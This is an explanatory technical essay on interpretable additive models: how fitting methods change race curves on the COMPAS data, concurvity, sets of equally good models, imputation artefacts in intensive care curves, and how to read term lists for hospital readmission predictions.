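Y = (1 − λ) log(X₁X₂) + λX₁X₂

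At λ = 0, the procedure found two logarithmic curves and no interaction. As λ increased, the curves became straighter and the interaction grew stronger but kept the same pattern. This matches the formula, where only the product contributes to the interaction, making it λ(X₁ − 0.5)(X₂ − 0.5).

If a sea view adds 50% to the price of any house, it adds $50,000 to a $100,000 house and $150,000 to a $300,000 one. An additive model of prices in dollars needs an interaction between the view and whatever makes the second house more expensive. A model of the natural logarithm of the price needs no interaction, because the view adds 0.405 to both. The California model predicts prices in dollars, so even its purified heat map may show interactions that a model of log prices would not need.

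## Three curves for race: the COMPAS data

The COMPAS data cover defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and record their demographic details, their crimes and whether they reoffended. Fairness researchers often use the data because earlier work suggested that the COMPAS risk score is racially biased. Chang and colleagues used a version with 6,172 defendants, 45.5% of whom reoffended, and six features, including race, sex and length of stay.

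An additive model gives race its own term, so anyone can look at its contribution. Chang and colleagues fitted three such models to the COMPAS data and found that they had similar accuracy but disagreed about race. In one model, the contribution of race is almost flat across the groups. The other two show an effect of race, which is strong in the spline model. The models also disagree about length of stay, which has no effect in one model but strongly raises predicted risk in the spline model.

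The three models have AUCs of 0.745, 0.742 and 0.743. Each AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.016 over five random splits of the data, so we can't choose between the models on accuracy. Purification can't explain why their curves for race differ, because none of the models has a heat map.

### How the fitting method decides what race gets

Chang and colleagues compared nine ways of fitting an additive model on ten datasets. Six are medical, and the others are COMPAS and datasets on income, card fraud and lost customers. The smallest has 457 cases and the largest 284,807. Five methods, including splines and the EBM, had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866. A boosted-tree model that allows interactions averaged 0.866, so these five additive models did about as well.

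The model with the flat race term is a "best-first" EBM, which always builds its next tree on the feature that reduces the error most. The model with the flat curve for length of stay is a fused lasso additive model (FLAM). It gives each value of a feature its own contribution but penalizes differences between the contributions of neighbouring values, so weak effects tend to come out flat. Both methods are sparse, meaning that they concentrate the prediction on a few features, but they can differ in which features they keep. Here, the FLAM model kept an effect of race that the best-first EBM dropped.

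The ordinary EBM of the time was a dense model, which spreads the prediction over many features. It used the same trees as the best-first version but cycled through the features, updating each in turn whether or not it was the most useful. Its plots show much larger effects of race and sex.

An invented example shows how the order alone can do this. Suppose features A and B each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, but the outcome depends only on A. Each step moves one feature's slope by 1% of the amount that would best fit the remaining error.

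| | Slope for A | Slope for B | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True relationship | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cycling, 200 rounds | 0.58 | 0.40 | 97% |
| Best-first, 170 steps | 0.82 | 0 | 97% |

The best-first method chooses A every time because A always explains more of the remaining error than B. The cyclic method also fits B in every round, so B accounts for much of what A would have explained. The cyclic slopes would also reach 1 and 0 after thousands more rounds, but boosting stops once predictions on held-out cases no longer improve.

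To measure sparsity, Chang and colleagues remove all the curves from a finished model, add them back one at a time from most to least useful, and record how quickly the error falls. A score near 0 means that very few features account for all of the reduction in error, and a score near 50 means that the reduction is spread across the features. On the pneumonia data, the best-first EBM scores 20.6 and the cyclic one 29.7. On COMPAS the scores are 17.0 and 18.3, although the race terms look quite different. Race adds little to the accuracy of either model, so including it barely changes the overall score.

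The EBM algorithm changed in 2024, after the version used in this comparison, and the default is now ten greedy steps for each cyclic one, according to CRAN's description of the setting. InterpretML's tuning guide advises that ratios above five give similar performance, but this does not guarantee similar curves. In InterpretML, setting the ratio to 0 restores something close to the dense behaviour that Chang and colleagues describe.

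### The losses for small groups

Chang and colleagues also argue that sparse models predict worse for minorities. They measure this with cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and a model that gave everyone 50% would score 0.693.

| Group | Defendants | Cyclic EBM | Best-first EBM | Cyclic EBM without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
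| All | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | 0.587 |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | 0.591 |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 | 0.544 |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.579 |

The best-first EBM's loss is 0.5% higher than the cyclic EBM's overall, but about 6% higher for Asian defendants (0.500 compared with 0.470). For these defendants, the best-first EBM gave the actual outcome a typical probability of 60.7%, compared with 62.5% for the cyclic EBM. Removing race from the cyclic EBM raises its loss for Asian defendants by almost as much, which suggests that the missing race effect accounts for most of the gap.

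But the gap is based on 31 people. Suppose the cyclic EBM's race term lowers the log odds of Asian defendants by 0.5 and the best-first model has no such term. If one more of the 31 had reoffended, the gap would have narrowed by 0.5/31, or 0.016, so two more would have erased it. For the 11 Native American defendants, the best-first model did better, contrary to the argument. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because it gives little weight to sex, since removing sex from the cyclic EBM also lowered this group's loss. With 11 people, chance is at least as good an explanation, and the paper gives no margins of error for any of the groups.

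Their census data on income have larger minority groups. On these data, the best-first EBM's loss was 5.3% higher overall, 5.2% to 5.6% higher for white, Black and Asian people, and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race the census recorded as "other". The claim that sparse models are worse for minorities therefore depends heavily on a few small groups, although the mechanism behind it is sound. A feature that matters only to a rare group can't reduce the total error much, so a best-first method is unlikely to choose it.

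### What a flat or steep race curve can show

In the invented example, the best-first model gives B a slope of zero, but its predictions still have a correlation of 0.9 with B because they depend entirely on A. A model of reoffending can likewise have a flat race term and still predict higher risk for one race if it uses another feature whose values differ between the races. Chang and colleagues give postcodes as an example of a feature that can carry racial bias without appearing to be about race.

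A variable can also have a direct effect even when its curve is flat. If B's true slope in the example were 0.1, the best-first method could still explain 97% of the variance with a slope of 0.9 for A and a flat curve for B.

The outcome can also be biased. Recidivism data usually record arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the person arrested. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, that group will have more past arrests and more new ones. The curve for past arrests can then account for the difference in new arrests, and the race term can be flat even though the policing was biased.

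A steep race curve is no more conclusive. The cyclic method gave B a slope of 0.40 when its true effect was zero. Race may also stand in for variables missing from the data, such as income or neighbourhood, and the causal cautions about the asthma term apply here too. A steep curve in these models also would not show that the COMPAS score is biased, because the models predict reoffending, not the score.

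Chang and colleagues concede that there is no easy way to tell which model is causally right. They prefer the dense model for finding bias because it shows people a possible problem they can then investigate. This is reasonable if someone does investigate, because a false alarm only creates some extra work, while a flat curve may lead people to stop looking. Comparing the groups' predicted risks with their actual outcomes is a more direct check on the predictions, and it doesn't depend on how the model divides each prediction among its curves.

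### Concurvity

The underlying problem is concurvity. Zhang and colleagues define it for feature i as the existence of functions h, from the family of curves that the method can fit, such that

hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ≠ᵢ hⱼ(xⱼ)

In words, some curve for feature i is nearly the same as a sum of curves for the other features. One can then add any multiple Δ of hᵢ to feature i's curve and subtract the same multiple of the other functions from theirs:

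Σ f(x) ≈ [fᵢ(xᵢ) + Δhᵢ(xᵢ)] + Σⱼ≠ᵢ [fⱼ(xⱼ) − Δhⱼ(xⱼ)]

The predictions hardly change, but every curve involved does. Centring doesn't prevent this, because the functions being exchanged can all be centred already.

A table of correlations between the features may not reveal the problem. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which X₁ is a standard normal variable and X₂ is its absolute value. Their correlation is zero, yet a V-shaped curve for X₁ reproduces X₂ exactly. Methods that fit more flexible curves can reproduce more relationships of this kind.

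The simulation mentioned in connection with the age curve is an example that Zhang and colleagues took from Kovács (2022). It has seven features, and the outcome is

Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

X₅ is itself X₃² plus a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so X₅³ is close to X₃⁶. Zhang and colleagues fitted additive models made of neural networks to three sets of features:

| Features in the model | Test error | Standard deviation over five fits |
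|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 | 0.010 |
| X₁, X₅, X₆ | 0.528 | 0.012 |
| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.539 | 0.009 |

Replacing X₅ with X₃ raises the error by 0.011, about as much as the error varies between fits of the same model. Even with perfect fits, the two models would have nearly the same error. The noise in Y has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is the lowest error any model can achieve on average, and removing X₅ raises that minimum only to about 0.502.

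The plots differ much more than the errors do. With the first set of three features, an analyst would see a curve for X₅ that rises like a cubic function, and no curve for X₃. With the second set, the analyst would instead see a curve for X₃ that stays nearly flat up to about 0.5 and then climbs steeply, and none for X₅. An analyst would need the formula to tell which feature is the direct cause, and nobody has the formula for reoffending.

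### Penalising correlated curves

Siems and colleagues propose reducing concurvity during training. They calculate the correlation between the contributions of each pair of features, average the absolute values over all pairs and add a multiple of this average to the loss as a penalty. If no two features' contributions are correlated, no curve can be a sum of the others, so perfect concurvity is impossible. In their experiments, a moderate penalty removed most of the correlation, reduced accuracy only slightly and made the features' importance more consistent between fits.

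Zhang and colleagues object that a unique answer is not necessarily informative. Siems and colleagues' own tests show that when two features are identical, the penalised model arbitrarily keeps one and drops the other. At a correlation of 0.9, it was more likely to keep the feature that truly mattered, but did not always do so. This may be good enough for a program that only has to make consistent decisions, but someone who wants to understand the data would not learn that the dropped feature could have worked just as well.

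Their other objection is that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. They simulated an outcome equal to min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, where the two features have a correlation of 0.9. As they increased the penalty, the correlation between the curves fell, but a nonlinear dependence remained, and it was still hard to tell what each feature contributed. The same problem occurs in the absolute-value example, where the penalty reduced the correlation between the two contributions from 0.92 to −0.03, but Siems and colleagues note that one is then roughly the absolute value of the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising a measure that also detects nonlinear dependence.

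Either kind of penalty could do harm when the question is about race. It pushes the model toward using either race or the features that overlap with it, rather than both. If the model uses the overlapping features instead, the race term goes flat for the same reason it did in the best-first EBM.

### The case for trees

Chang and colleagues choose the fitting method by its record. They rank five methods on six properties and add up the ranks, so a lower total is better. The cyclic EBM has the lowest total at 12.5, followed by XGBoost with one-split trees at 13, FLAM at 17, splines at 22 and logistic regression at 25.5.

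One of the six properties is density, which the paper counts as a virtue because dense models make bias easier to see. Without it, XGBoost would lead with 9, and the EBM (11.5) would be barely ahead of FLAM (12). The EBM therefore ranks first only if we accept that spreading effects across features is good. Trees generally do better than splines whether or not density is counted.

The simulations with known curves give some support to cyclic over best-first fitting. On the worst-case score for recovering the true curves, the cyclic EBM averaged 38.1 and the best-first version 22.8. But the six datasets in that test do not include COMPAS, so the test is not evidence about which of the race curves is closest to the truth.

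Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022), who had no part in developing the EBM, found a similar contrast in *GAM(e) Changer or Not?*, a comparison of five additive models on twelve datasets, mostly with default settings. On the census income data, the EBM treated several features as almost equally important, while GAMI-Net, a neural network version, relied mostly on one feature that may have absorbed the effects of others. The two models' F1 scores, which balance false alarms against missed cases, were close, at 0.866 and 0.856. The researchers list the EBM's lack of sparsity as a drawback because it makes the model harder to read, but they accept that a dense model can reveal bias.

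### Looking at many good models

An alternative is to stop looking for the single right model. Statisticians call the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts an early case. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring models at Fair Isaac, found that all his models with 27 to 36 features performed the same on test data.

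Zhong, Chen and colleagues calculate such a set directly in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023). They describe an additive model by a list ω of the heights of all the steps in its curves. They count a model as good if its loss L(ω), which includes penalties for large contributions and for many steps, is at most θ. In most of their experiments, θ is 1% above the lowest possible loss. The losses of the cyclic and best-first EBMs for COMPAS differ by 0.5%, so both would be good by a standard of this kind.

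If the positions of the steps are fixed, the loss near the best model ω* is shaped roughly like a bowl, and the good models fill an ellipsoid around it:

½(ω − ω*)ᵀH(ω − ω*) ≤ θ − L(ω*)

The matrix H measures how sharply the loss rises in each direction. Concurvity makes the ellipsoid long in some directions, because raising one curve while lowering another hardly changes the loss. An algorithm then adjusts the ellipsoid to be as large as possible while keeping nearly all of it inside the true set.

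Zhong and colleagues can use the ellipsoid to calculate the smallest and largest importance that a feature has in any good model, where importance is the average size of its contributions. In data on diabetes, blood glucose is the most important feature throughout. In their version of the COMPAS data, with 6,907 people and seven features, the number of prior offences has a slightly higher minimum than age. The range for race would be more useful than any of the three curves. A minimum near zero with a large maximum would mean that the data don't determine how much race contributes.

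The set can also show whether a detail in a curve is common among good models. Zhong and colleagues drew 10,000 models from the ellipsoid for some intensive care data. A sudden drop in one curve appeared in 7,012 of them, about 70%, but in some of the others the curve jumped up at the same place. Only 0.012% of the patients, or about three people, were in that step. The 70% depends on the 1% threshold and counts every model in the ellipsoid equally, so it is not the probability that the drop is real.

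Users can also request a different curve, and the program finds the good model closest to the request. When the researchers asked it to remove a jump from a blood pressure curve, the closest good model still had a small jump. Restricting the search to good models guards against edits that fit the data badly, but it would be the wrong safeguard for an edit like the asthma repair, where the right curve may fit the data worse.

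Zhang and colleagues think showing experts several models is the best compromise currently available. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult in practice, because there are very many possible arrangements of steps, each with its own ellipsoid, and it is unclear how a person could take them all in.

### Letting each reader choose

Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, tried to match the model to the reader. They trained 92 EBMs to predict demand for shared bicycles, and each explained at least 83% of the variance. The models differed in which features they left out, how many heat maps they had, how detailed the curves were and whether some curves were restricted to only rising or only falling.

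The 108 participants, all with management experience, rated how helpful various models were. For 53 of them, an algorithm used the ratings to find a model that suited them, and the other 55 got a randomly chosen model. Everyone then wrote five insights for managers, which the researchers scored for how specific they were, how well they used the business context and how complex the analysis was.

The 53 people ended up with 44 different models. Handing out 92 models to them at random would produce about 40 different ones on average, so the count alone is weak evidence that readers' needs differ, although Rosenberger and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. The ratings are better evidence, because some people consistently liked models in which the temperature and wind curves could go in only one direction, while others consistently disliked them.

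Matching the model to the reader did not improve the insights, which averaged 1.82 out of 6 with a matched model and 1.88 with a random one. Perceived usefulness, ease of use and mental effort did not differ significantly either. The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since the models had at most five features and most of the insights just described the plots.

Choosing a model by preference is fairly harmless with the bicycle data, but with COMPAS it could determine whether a reader sees a curve for race at all. The experiment allowed a feature to be left out, and the cyclic EBM has a loss of 0.587 without race and 0.586 with it. A court official who preferred fewer plots could be given the model without race on the grounds that it predicts equally well.

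## Dips and spikes in intensive care curves

Chang and colleagues also compared fitting methods on MIMIC-II, a public database of intensive care at a Boston hospital. Their version covers 24,508 patients, of whom 12.25% died. The EBM's curves for lung function and blood pressure both show sudden drops in the predicted risk of death. The method used to fill in missing data caused the drop in the lung function curve, but the cause of the drop in the blood pressure curve is still uncertain.

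### The drop in the P/F curve

The P/F ratio measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. It is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood, in millimetres of mercury, divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A healthy person breathing ordinary air has a ratio of about 100/0.21, or 476, and low values indicate damaged lungs. The curve falls as the ratio rises, as expected, but it has a deep, narrow drop at 332.

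In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) report the same drop in their own EBM, at about 323. Neither paper explains the small difference in where the drop occurs. They report that 60% of the patients have no measured P/F ratio, because doctors tend not to measure it in people who seem to be breathing well. Whoever prepared the data replaced the missing values with the average of the measured ones, a common practice called mean imputation. Since doctors mostly measure sick patients, some 14,700 fairly healthy people received a value typical of the sick.

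The model correctly fits the low death rate at this value, but it can't distinguish the patients whose ratio was actually measured. Suppose the contribution at the drop, which contains 60% of patients, is −0.4. The other 40% must then average +0.6, because the curve is centred and 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. A patient with a measured ratio of 324 gets −0.4 when about +0.6 would be right. If everything else about this patient is average, the model predicts an 8.6% probability of death instead of 20.3%.

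Few patients have a measured ratio that close to the average, so the error hardly affects accuracy. Chen and colleagues point out that editing the curve can't fix it, because any height that is right for the measured patients is wrong for the unmeasured ones. Modelers have to separate the two groups in the data before fitting.

A smooth curve makes the problem harder to see and spreads it to more patients. Chang and colleagues' spline could not bend sharply enough to follow the drop, so it became distorted between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk there. Its AUC was 0.828 and the EBM's was 0.834, a smaller difference than the variation between random splits of the data. FLAM, the method that favours flat curves, showed the drop, although the paper's conclusion lists FLAM with splines as poor at detecting mean imputation.

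### Zeros and gaps in the pneumonia curves

In the pneumonia data, normal or unmeasured heart rates are coded as 0, which at least keeps them separate from the recorded ones. Chen and colleagues' model gives patients at 0 a contribution of −0.04, and it gives a constant +0.22 between 38 and 125, where there are no data. A reader could mistakenly conclude that a normal heart rate is more dangerous than a heart rate of 0.

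Where a range contains no patients, the curve shows only what the model would predict for a patient there. A tree gives every value between two cuts the same contribution, so the curve's height across the gap comes from patients at its edges, whose heart rates are abnormally low or high. A spline would draw a smooth bend between the same two groups. Chen and colleagues expect boosted trees, random forests and neural networks to make the same mistake, since they also have no training data in the gap.

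The gap does no harm as long as hospitals keep coding normal rates as 0. If a hospital installed monitors that recorded every rate, most patients would move from 0 into the gap. Their contributions would rise by 0.26, turning a predicted probability of 10% into 12.6% with no change in their health. Chen and colleagues therefore lower the line in the gap to about the level at 0. This edit is possible because no patients are in the gap, but it treats a rate of 120 as equally safe as a rate of 70, which can't be checked against the data.

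An ordinary histogram of patient counts under the curve would show the gap, but readers may miss it. Because one bar holds 91% of patients, the bars for the other 1,300 or so are so short that a reader can hardly tell few patients from none. Plotting the counts on a logarithmic scale, or leaving the curve blank where the count is zero, makes the difference clear.

The curve for blood urea nitrogen also uses 0 for untested patients, but it has no such obvious gap. Healthy values are between 10 and 20, but Caruana and colleagues report that most patients are at 0. The left end of the curve describes these untested patients, from whom the model has learned nothing about unusually low urea. Because the curve is low at 0, stays low up to 30 and is higher from 50 to 200, it can be misread as showing that less urea is always better.

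Coding missing values as 0 may also affect the heat maps. Three of the five that Caruana and colleagues print include urea, and the row at 0 in each contains the patients without a urea measurement. If the database also codes missing sodium as 0, one corner of the urea and sodium map contains patients who had neither test. A strong colour there could reflect which blood tests doctors ordered together rather than a chemical interaction between urea and sodium.

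### Giving missing values their own place

Chen and colleagues recommend coding missing values as a number that no real measurement can have, such as −1 for the P/F ratio. A tree can split between −1 and the lowest real value, which gives the unmeasured patients their own step in the curve. A spline would connect −1 smoothly to the real values, so it needs a separate yes-or-no feature for "missing".

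Values that are missing for different reasons may need separate codes. Chen and colleagues give an example from US records of births and infant deaths in 2013. For 10% of the births, the father's education is missing because the area still used a 1989 form that did not ask for it. Other fathers declined to answer. The model gives the first group a risk slightly below average and the second a risk slightly above it, and a shared code would have blended them. The areas using the old form were switching to the new one, so the contribution for "not asked" describes a group that was shrinking and probably changing.

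More sophisticated imputation does not remove the problem. MissForest uses random forests to predict each missing value from the patient's other features, and nearest-neighbour imputation fills in the average value from similar patients. On the P/F data, both methods scatter the unmeasured patients over values from 0 to 800. This lowers the predicted risk of measured patients across the whole range, yet nothing in the curve looks odd. In the urea curve, the same methods produce many small spikes.

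To show this effect, Chen and colleagues add a large constant to every imputed value before fitting, so that imputed and measured values can't overlap. They then subtract the constant and draw the two curves on the same axes. The curve for P/F values imputed by MissForest is much lower than the curve for measured values, so patients with the same P/F value have quite different risks.

At sea level, air pressure keeps the ratio below about 700, even in perfect lungs. This casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' further argument that the imputed values are too low because healthy ratios are near 1000. Recorded values near 1000 probably come from dividing a blood oxygen measurement by an oxygen setting from another time, for example 300 mmHg measured on pure oxygen divided by a later setting of 30%. The far end of the curve may therefore also be a product of record-keeping.

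McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, go further and let a missing value change the other curves. If the P/F ratio is missing, the curve for breathing rate can take a different shape because the prediction now relies more on breathing rate. With d features, this creates up to d(d − 1) + 2d terms, or 2,162 for the 46 pneumonia features, so the method penalizes every step it uses. The method improved accuracy on data with artificially deleted values, but only matched imputation on data with only natural gaps. Its advantage on the latter is that the model is easier to read, because imputing a feature from several others makes its contribution depend on all of them, which a single curve can't show.

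They also prove that filling in every missing value correctly can make the best possible prediction worse. If doctors skip a test when a patient looks well, a missing result indicates that the patient looked well, and the test's true value may not contain that information.

### Detecting imputation from the curves

Mean imputation leaves a feature's average unchanged, so an analyst who receives a finished dataset still knows where to look for a spike. Chen and colleagues automated the search by measuring how abruptly the slope changes at each step of a curve. For steps of equal width, their measure is proportional to

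f(next) − 2f(this) + f(previous)

This is zero on a straight stretch. In the invented P/F example, where −0.4 has +0.6 on either side, it is 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2. An outlier detection algorithm then flags the most extreme 5% or so of all steps in the model, and the program reports any feature whose average falls in a flagged step.

Of the 13 continuous features in the intensive care data, the program flagged four. At a 5% rate, chance alone would produce fewer than one flag. One was heart rate, whose spike the researchers had not noticed. They did not check whether the flagged features led to worse predictions for real patients. The program also can't detect imputed values spread along the axis, such as MissForest's.

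*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) tested a language model on such inspections. GPT-4 correctly identified the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves when asked to list several candidates first. The test did not require it to explain what caused the jump, which is harder than finding it.

A contribution for "missing" can also show whether values are missing at random. If they are, the patients without a value are an average group, and their contribution should be close to zero. Chen and colleagues divide the contribution by its standard error and reject randomness if the result is too large. To compare this with Little's test, the standard method, they deleted ages at random from 200 datasets and according to the patients' other features from another 200. The table shows how often each test rejected randomness.

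| Ages deleted | Random: Little's test | Random: EBM test | Not random: Little's test | Not random: EBM test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 8.0% | 100% | 91.0% |
| 20% | 7.0% | 0.5% | 100% | 88.5% |
| 30% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 89.0% |

When many values are missing, Chen and colleagues' test raises fewer false alarms than Little's test, so they call it more reliable. But a test at the 0.05 level should raise false alarms 5% of the time, as Little's test roughly does, and theirs misses about one in ten non-random cases. Its advantage is that readers can see the result on the curve. A contribution near zero doesn't prove that values are missing randomly, since an unusual group can happen to have average risk.

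One can investigate why values are missing by fitting a second EBM that predicts whether a measurement is absent. For sodium, this model's AUC was about 0.98. A missing bilirubin value added 0.93 to the log odds that sodium was also missing, while any measured bilirubin value subtracted 0.4, probably because the larger standard blood panel includes both tests. For urea, a normal body temperature made a missing value more likely, which fits the idea that doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem well.

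### Blood pressure dips at 175, 200 and 225

In the curve for systolic blood pressure, risk generally rises at the high end but dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors probably use these numbers as treatment thresholds, so patients just above each one receive more aggressive care and die less often. Only the tree-based methods showed the dips, which the spline and FLAM smoothed or flattened.

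In their study of round-number thresholds, Lengerich and colleagues simulated how such a rule would affect a curve. They combined four kinds of treatment benefit with strict or loose use of a threshold. The invented death rates below follow the same logic, for a treatment that brings every treated patient's risk to 10%. Under the strict rule, doctors treat everyone from 200 up. Under the loose rule, the share they treat rises steadily from 0% at 180 to 100% at 220.

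| Measurement | Untreated | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 190 | 14% | 14% | 13% |
| 200 | 15% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 210 | 16% | 10% | 11.5% |
| 220 | 17% | 10% | 10% |

The strict rule produces a cliff at 200, while the loose rule produces a low hump peaking at about 185, with no jump at the threshold. Three sharp dips would therefore require doctors to follow three separate thresholds closely, which seems a lot to expect when they must also consider everything else about a patient.

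Chang and colleagues did not compare the dips with treatment records, and their simulation with a smooth true curve weakens the treatment explanation. The tree methods learned a similar drop at 175 and jump at 225 there, which treatment could not have caused because the deaths were simulated. The blood pressures came from the real patients, so the cause may lie in how those values are distributed, for example in having few patients at high pressures. Treatment may still contribute to the original dips.

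Rounding can also cause a spike. Staff who read a pressure by hand may write down 200 for anything close to it, while a monitor records 197 or 203. If patients with hand-recorded pressures differ in how ill they are from those on monitors, the curve will have a spike at 200. One check is to leave out everyone recorded at exactly 200 and refit the model. A spike from rounding should disappear, but a difference between patients below and above a treatment threshold should remain.

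Lengerich and colleagues' test for jumps, described with the age curve, can't distinguish treatment from record-keeping, and the P/F drop would pass it easily. The test is also biased towards finding a jump if it uses the same patients the curve was fitted to. Their second test detects places where a rising curve turns downwards. It doesn't flag valleys, which usually mark a healthy range, but it would not distinguish treatment from record-keeping either.

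Treatment records are better evidence, and the newest of their three intensive care datasets, with 76,540 hospitalizations, includes them. Risk rises with blood sodium above the healthy range but falls again from 150 milliequivalents per litre, where doctors begin giving more water and electrolytes. The fall appears in all three datasets. This supports a treatment effect much more strongly than the blood pressure dips do, although it is still a correlation.

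Risk and treatment match less closely for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Risk is highest between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre and then falls sharply. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, jumps at 3 and again at 6. If the therapy explained the fall, we would expect risk to drop after the first jump, but it stays at its peak. Another possible explanation is that some patients with very high creatinine may have long-standing kidney disease and regular dialysis, which could make the same reading less alarming than in someone whose kidneys have just failed.

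## Three patients and 4,456 terms: hospital readmission

The readmission model is too large to read plot by plot. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 from 2013. Each patient has 3,956 features, including test results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier hospital stays. The model has 4,456 terms, so it must have 500 heat maps in addition to a curve for each feature, out of 7.8 million possible pairs of features. Its AUC is 0.783, compared with 0.780 without the heat maps, 0.784 for LogitBoost and 0.752 for logistic regression.

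Instead of the whole model, the paper shows its predictions for three patients. For each term, one finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reads off the height of the curve. Sorting these heights gives a list that runs from the term that raises the patient's risk most to the one that lowers it most. The paper prints the top six for each patient. These are the lists for the two patients at high risk:

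| Patient 1 | Contribution | Patient 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient visits ever | +0.3140 | Prednisone | +0.3334 |
| Inpatient visits, last 12 months | +0.3017 | Etoposide | +0.3144 |
| Inpatient visits, last 6 months | +0.2780 | Mesna | +0.2536 |
| Inpatient visits, last 3 months | +0.2144 | Doxorubicin | +0.2451 |
| Amoxicillin | +0.1990 | Dexamethasone | +0.2102 |
| Verapamil | +0.1867 | Ondansetron | +0.1830 |
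| **Sum** | **+1.4938** | **Sum** | **+1.5397** |

Patient 1 has a 93.26% predicted probability of readmission and has been an inpatient 40 times, 19 of them in the last year. Caruana and colleagues infer a persistent infection from the patient's use of amoxicillin, an antibiotic, and probable heart disease from the use of verapamil, which treats high blood pressure and angina. Patient 2 has a predicted probability of 92.64% and has received cancer drugs, steroids and a drug for nausea. They infer aggressive chemotherapy for a cancer that may not be responding.

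The researchers acknowledge that those explanations are their own. The model has learned only that high doses of these drugs are associated with readmission. Some chemotherapy requires a hospital stay every few weeks, so patient 2 might be returning for scheduled treatment. The paper calls the outcome "all-cause" readmission but does not specify whether planned stays count.

Patient 2's six terms add up to 1.54, which multiplies the odds of readmission by exp(1.54), or about 4.7. The paper says that these terms alone triple the odds, but "triple" is closer to the change in probability. Adding 1.54 to the log odds of the average rate, 8.91%, gives a probability of 31.3%, which is 3.5 times as high.

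### What the six terms leave out

A probability of 31.3% is still far below 92.64%. The next table shows how much of each prediction the printed terms account for, in log odds, with the average readmission rate as the baseline.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 93.26% | 92.64% | 8.73% |
| Prediction in log odds | +2.63 | +2.53 | −2.35 |
| Difference from the average rate (−2.32) | +4.95 | +4.86 | −0.02 |
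| Six printed terms | +1.49 | +1.54 | +0.20 |
| The other 4,450 terms | +3.46 | +3.32 | −0.22 |

For patients 1 and 2, the six printed terms account for less than a third of the difference. No unprinted term can contribute more than the sixth printed term, which is 0.1867 for patient 1, so it would take at least 19 more terms to make up that patient's remaining 3.46. The same calculation for patient 2 also gives 19. A list that accounted for either prediction would therefore have at least 25 terms, and more if any unprinted terms lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues say that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to a patient.

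The average rate only approximates the baseline. The model's true constant is probably lower, as in the earlier centring example, which would make the unexplained part even larger for patients 1 and 2.

Another check, which doesn't need the baseline, is to set terms to zero, the level of an average patient, and recompute the prediction. The paper gives frequent hospital stays as the main reason for patient 1's high prediction. The four visit terms add up to 1.11, and setting them all to zero lowers the prediction only from 93% to 82%. Some of the remaining terms may also describe visits, such as those to the emergency room, but the four printed ones leave much of the high prediction unexplained. Setting all six of patient 2's drug terms to zero still leaves a probability of 73%.

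Patient 3 shows the opposite problem. All six printed terms raise this patient's risk, by 0.20 in total, which would take the average rate to 10.6%. Yet the prediction is 8.73%, slightly below average. Other terms probably lower the risk, and a list of the largest increases can't include them. The paper mentions that patient 3's inpatient and emergency risk factors are all low, which is probably the most useful fact about this patient, but it isn't in the plots. The table's total of −0.22 for the unprinted terms is uncertain. If the true constant were below −2.54, those terms would add up to a small increase. Printing both ends of the sorted list, the constant, and a line for "all other terms" would remove the doubt.

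Patient 3's contributions are so small that their signs mean little. The fourth is +0.025 for a blood test result that the paper describes as typical and low-risk, and the sixth is +0.022 for a small number of outpatient visits, which the paper treats as reassuring. Both can be positive because zero means average rather than healthy. On the curve for recent outpatient visits, a few visits raise the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 in a year lower it, because many patients who visit that often come in regularly for dialysis.

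Feature names also need careful reading. The second term on patient 3's list is "malignant adenomatous neoplasm", which the paper describes as a benign abdominal tumour. Malignant means cancerous, not benign, so a doctor who relied on the description would misunderstand the patient's condition.

### One history, four contributions

Patient 1's four visit counts overlap. The patient had four stays in the last three months, six in the three months before that, nine in the previous six months and 21 earlier. The four most recent stays count towards all four terms, and the next six count towards three of them. The four terms therefore measure the same history, although the list makes them look like four separate reasons for concern.

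Their sum of 1.11 multiplies the odds by about three. As a single entry, it would top the list, at more than five times amoxicillin's contribution. Splitting can also hide a fact completely. If the model had spread the same 1.11 over ten similar counts, each would contribute about 0.11, and none would make the top six.

Because of concurvity, the model's split of the total among the visit counts is partly arbitrary. The sum is more stable, since an amount that moves from one visit term to another stays within the group. Patient 2's drugs could also form a group, because doctors often give several of them together. A display that started with "inpatient visits: +1.11" and let the reader expand the group would be shorter and more reliable than the list of separate terms.

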